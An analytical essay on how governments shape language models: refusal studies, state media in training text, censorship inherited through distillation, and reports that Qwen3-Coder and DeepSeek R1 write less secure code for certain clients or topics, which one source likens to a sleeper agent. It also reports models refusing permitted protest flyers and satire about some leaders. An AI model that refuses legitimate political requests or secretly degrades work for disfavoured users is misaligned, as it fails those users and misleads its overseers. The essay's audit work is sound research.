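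American models also treat some other countries' leaders with special care. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, eight of them American, for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). In March it asked them, in English and from an address in Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34 percent of requests about the five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14 percent of requests about the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

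Chance is unlikely to explain the higher refusal rates for restrictive countries. Four of them had the highest rates, Taiwan came fifth and the last restrictive country sixth. Five countries can occupy ten ranks in 252 ways, and only two of these separate the groups at least this well, so the probability of such a result by chance is 2/252, or 0.8 percent. But the models differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and 16 percent of the others, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent and 0 percent. GPT-5.2 treated both groups alike, and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests.

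The Board says it cannot determine the cause. Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the King of Thailand and wrote that doing so would violate lèse-majesté laws, but the reasons a model gives are poor evidence of the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote that it did not make protest flyers against any political figure, "regardless of country", but it produced all five that the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

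A plausible explanation is that developers train models to avoid putting people at risk, and that the models have read about Thais imprisoned for insulting the king. Thai law would then be one of the causes of the refusal, but this would be state influence rather than a state mandate, because the law required nothing of Google.

Taiwan does not fit that explanation. It has no enforced law of this kind, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 percent for the other four free countries. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 47.5 percent and 7.5 percent. The Board's table of Taiwan results appears to have swapped the DeepSeek and Gemini labels, since the figures match the totals in the text only when the labels are switched. DeepSeek's V3 therefore probably refused 25 percent of the Taiwan requests, not the 5 percent listed for it.

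### State media in the training text

A government can also influence a model by controlling the newspapers and websites from which it learns. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, which *Nature* published in 2026, traced this route in six studies:

1. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for copies of about 530,000 newspaper articles scripted by the government and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched.
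2. They gave American models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of this material. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, so they had probably seen them in training.
3. They trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its Chinese answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time.
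4. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. Nine readers, who saw the answers in one language and without labels, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75 percent of pairs. On subjects other than China, they picked it about half the time. When judge models compared the answers, the share ranged from 69 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88 percent for Claude Opus.
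5. They repeated the comparison with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Party, and found the same pattern.
6. They compared English with the national language for 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of that language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more its own language favoured its government.

For the first study, Waight and colleagues counted two documents as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. If each document has 100 different sequences and they share 20, the similarity is 20/√(100 × 100) = 0.2. Human readers generally suspected copying in the matches. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a company could not remove most of this text by blocking official websites.

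The third study provides the best evidence of cause because the researchers controlled the training text. Training on any kind of Chinese text made Llama more favourable to the government, probably in part because the model had seen little Chinese before. But the scripted articles had a stronger effect than random web pages or other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original Llama said yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democracy.

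However, a concentrated dose near the end of training differs from a small share of a company's whole training data. The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries without a free press may differ in other ways, such as how much independent writing exists online in their language. Waight and colleagues concede that each study's results could have other explanations, and base their argument on all six studies together.

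An American developer's model can pick up a state's slant without anyone ordering the developer to train it in. The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department instructs newspapers, other websites copy the articles, a program collects the pages, and a company in California trains a model on them. Waight and colleagues describe the influence so far as indirect and unintentional. A Chinese developer's model could pick up a slant in the same way, so an official-sounding answer from Qwen is not by itself evidence that Alibaba trained the slant into it on purpose.

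State media in the training data explain slanted answers better than they explain refusals. A scripted article may call the protests of 1989 political turmoil, but it won't include a chatbot's apology for being unable to discuss them. If a model refuses to discuss Tiananmen but answers questions about comparable foreign events, the refusal is therefore stronger evidence of post-training than a slanted answer would be.

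The language of the answer is another clue, though a less reliable one. For *Model Audit*, an updated web page, Waight's team tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All of them were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek's Chinese answer was judged more favourable in only 59 percent of the comparisons about China, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. The team ranks it as the most pro-China model in both languages.

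A slant that came only from Chinese text should be weaker in English. DeepSeek's slant is uniform across the two languages, which suggests that the company trained the model to slant its answers. This is not proof, because scripted Chinese articles also shifted Llama's English answers a little. The page measures slant but not refusals, the clearest form of censorship, because it leaves out every question that a model refused in either language. This removed 22.5 percent of the questions for DeepSeek and 23.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

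Slant can also be both absorbed and mandated. If a company dropped foreign news to satisfy China's limits on "illegal" training content, state media would make up a larger share of the remaining text, and the rule would have caused the slant that the model absorbed from it.

### Inheritance from another model

The two main ways for a developer to build on another company's model are to train its weights further or to use distillation, in which the developer trains its own model (the "student") to imitate the other model (the "teacher"). Either method could introduce censorship that the developer never wanted.

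In July 2026 Semafor reported that CTGT, a San Francisco company, had distilled a DeepSeek model without passing on its censorship. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed. The distilled model answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, writing as cgorlla, describes how the company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The company then tested the teacher and the students on 152 pairs of questions, such as one about the Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for the Chinese and foreign questions differed by 45 points. Every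 student stayed within one point of the GPT-OSS model it started from.

The students therefore never acquired the censorship in the first place. GPT-OSS had no comparable gap before training, and the finance training data contained nothing sensitive about China. The result was worth checking, although several readers called it obvious, because experiments on "subliminal learning" have shown that a student can pick up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers that never mention owls. The preference transferred only when the two models came from the same family, probably because models that start from the same weights respond to training in similar ways. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do not start from the same weights, so CTGT had expected no transfer.

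By contrast, Rager and colleagues found that one of DeepSeek's own distilled models, Meta's Llama 3.3 trained on R1's output, refused Party-sensitive questions that the original Llama had answered. Naseh and colleagues also examined the distilled models and tried several ways of deliberately passing censorship to a student model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding as censorship that persists across languages and "transfers to models distilled from it". The starting weights were American here too, so American weights do not by themselves protect a model from acquiring censorship.

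The difference most likely comes from the training data. CTGT's data covered only finance, while DeepSeek was passing on R1's general abilities and may have included political questions in its data, which it has not published.

Building directly on Chinese weights carries a greater risk. Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies in *Guided Intelligence*, a study for the China Media Project with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Some of the companies were Chinese and others built on Chinese models. None of the models was completely free of what the Party calls guidance of public opinion. Developers who built on the Chinese models struggled to remove it, and it survived in versions that no longer refused to answer.

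*Guided Intelligence* does not contradict CTGT, because the developers in the study began with weights that already contained the slant. The study is qualitative, so it cannot show how much slant each model inherited. Its definition of slant also includes subtle favourable framing, which a test like CTGT's might miss. In India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, developers had adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights. A slant in such a model could come from China, from the country where it was adapted, or from both.

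In the headline of an August story, Staunstrup claims that Chinese censorship is leaking into American AI, but the story is not independent evidence of inheritance. It relies on the same experiment as the Semafor report it links to, and Semafor reached the opposite conclusion.

*Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports newer figures from Hirundo, the company that sells modified models. Hirundo tested 17 "decision models" that other companies had built on Qwen. These models judge whether an AI system may carry out a request. Hirundo gave each model 496 pairs of requests. Each pair had one request about China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere, and Hirundo measured how much more restrictively the model rated the request about China on a 100-point scale.

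| Decision model | Built on | Extra restriction on China |
|---|---|---|
| d3 (vLLM Semantic Router) | Qwen3.8-27B | +23.1 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2 (Perplexity) | Qwen3.8-27B | +16.0 |
| clef (Cloudflare) | Qwen3.8-27B | +10.1 |
| StartLux 2B Instant | Qwen3.5-2B | +11.0 |
| joey-1 (Base Labs) | Qwen3.5-2B | +1.3 |
| Gemini Decision 1 (Google) | not Qwen | +5.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | not Qwen | −0.2 |

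Leybovich concludes that the bias comes from Qwen and not from the companies' own data. The gaps suggest that the models inherited the bias from Qwen, but models on the same Qwen base differ by as much as 13 points, so later training must matter too. Google's model, which is not built on Qwen, also has a gap, though a smaller one. Hirundo's patch reduced the gap by 46 to 82 percent in every model except joey-1. This does not identify the source either, because a patch designed to make a model treat the two sides alike could work wherever the difference began.

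Chinese models can also inherit behaviour from American ones. Staunstrup reports that in July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and that China replied that American companies distil Chinese ones just as much. If a Chinese developer trained a model on Claude's answers, some of that model's reluctance to help with protests could have come from Claude.

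### Insecure code and the question of intent

Hirundo found that the security of Qwen3-Coder's programs varies with the client, which raises the question of purpose most directly. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that programs for an American defence contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one, a gap of about 11 percentage points.

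Hirundo ran the downloaded model itself, so any real difference must lie in the weights. But the difference may not be real. With 190 programs for each contractor, chance alone would produce a gap of 11 points or more about 2.5 percent of the time. If none of the eleven tasks from which Hirundo picked this one had a real gap, the chance that at least one would look this convincing is

1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.24,

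or nearly one in four. Luria reports that the gap disappeared once Hirundo had removed the model's "CCP alignment", and takes this as proof of where the flaw lies. A gap that was partly luck would also tend to shrink in any second test. The company sells this kind of modification, and by 1 November anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*.

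Two earlier tests make it more likely that the effect is real. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek's R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Luria gives the rates of insecure code as 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned Tibet and 19 percent when it did not.

The consultancy Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and an American one, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Luria recounts that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the client was the American government. But Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* lists 27 combinations of client and place, in two languages. If the trials were spread evenly, each model had only about ten for each combination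 in each language.

Even a well-established effect would not show intent. Luria compares Qwen to a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, but does not settle on a cause. The flaw could be a side effect of censorship, since a model that has learned to be unhelpful about Falun Gong might also do careless work for a Falun Gong website. That explanation fits CrowdStrike's triggers better than it fits the name of an American defence contractor, which is not a forbidden subject.

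An auditor could look for a more ordinary cause by naming contractors from many countries in prompts, including countries that have no dispute with Beijing. To show that the faulty code was intended, someone would need to find training examples that pair certain clients with faulty code, or instructions to create such examples.

### What internal evidence could add

Auditors could strengthen the evidence linking a model's behaviour to a state by testing the model before and after post-training, finding when the behaviour appears, and checking the refused subjects against official lists. These comparisons would help because the possible causes predict different results.

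| Cause | Before post-training | After post-training | Subjects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule carried out in post-training | Mostly open | Refuses or slants | Those the rule covers, even obscure ones |
| State media in the text | Already slanted, few refusals | Still slanted | Those that state media cover most |
| Company's own caution | Mostly open | Refuses | Similar subjects in every country |
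| Distillation from a censored model | Mostly open | Resembles the teacher | The teacher's forbidden subjects |

Rager's comparison of Llama 3.3 with DeepSeek's version of it is a partial example of the first test. The refusals appeared only after DeepSeek's training, so Meta's training text cannot be the cause. But DeepSeek was passing on R1's behaviour, and the comparison doesn't show how R1 acquired it. The comparison also used only the models' answers. An auditor could extend it to internal representations by looking for the political refusal direction in both models, as Reblitz-Richardson did for general refusals in OLMo-3.

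A base model is harder to question than a finished one because it continues text instead of answering. An auditor could have the base model complete a neutral encyclopedia entry about June 1989, or use a probe to compare how it represents true and official accounts. If the base model represented the killings as fact and only the finished model avoided discussing them, the developer's post-training would be the most likely cause.

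In Waight's third study, the researchers trained Llama on added text, tested it after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and saw the slant grow with each kind of text. An auditor of Qwen, who doesn't control its training, would need checkpoints that Alibaba had saved. With those, the auditor could check whether a feature such as the one the crosscoder found in Qwen3-8B appears gradually over months of pretraining or suddenly during safety training.

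Slant in the Qwen family was already rising between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, before the national standard took effect in November 2025. This timing weakens the case that the standard itself, through its limit on refusals, pushed companies towards slanted answers, though the tests that Axios reported in 2024 could have done so.

Official lists could provide the most specific evidence, but a match on a well-known sensitive subject proves little, because any cautious company would think of Tiananmen without being told. A match on something obscure would be much stronger evidence. If a model refused an unremarkable phrase on a list but answered similar phrases that were not on it, coincidence and general caution would be poor explanations.

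Researchers do not have the official lists, so they have used substitutes. Naseh's and Qiu's teams drew on an archive of deleted articles, and Liu and colleagues compared the models' refusals with the known priorities of China's censors. These methods can test whether a model avoids what the state suppresses elsewhere, but they cannot show that the developer worked from an official list, because a company could have learned the same boundaries by watching Chinese social media.

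Comparing internal representations cannot show whether a company obeyed a rule or guessed what the government would like, because it would train the model on the same examples in either case. Only documents or testimony could show that. The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publish the government requests that affect their models' output and tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer.
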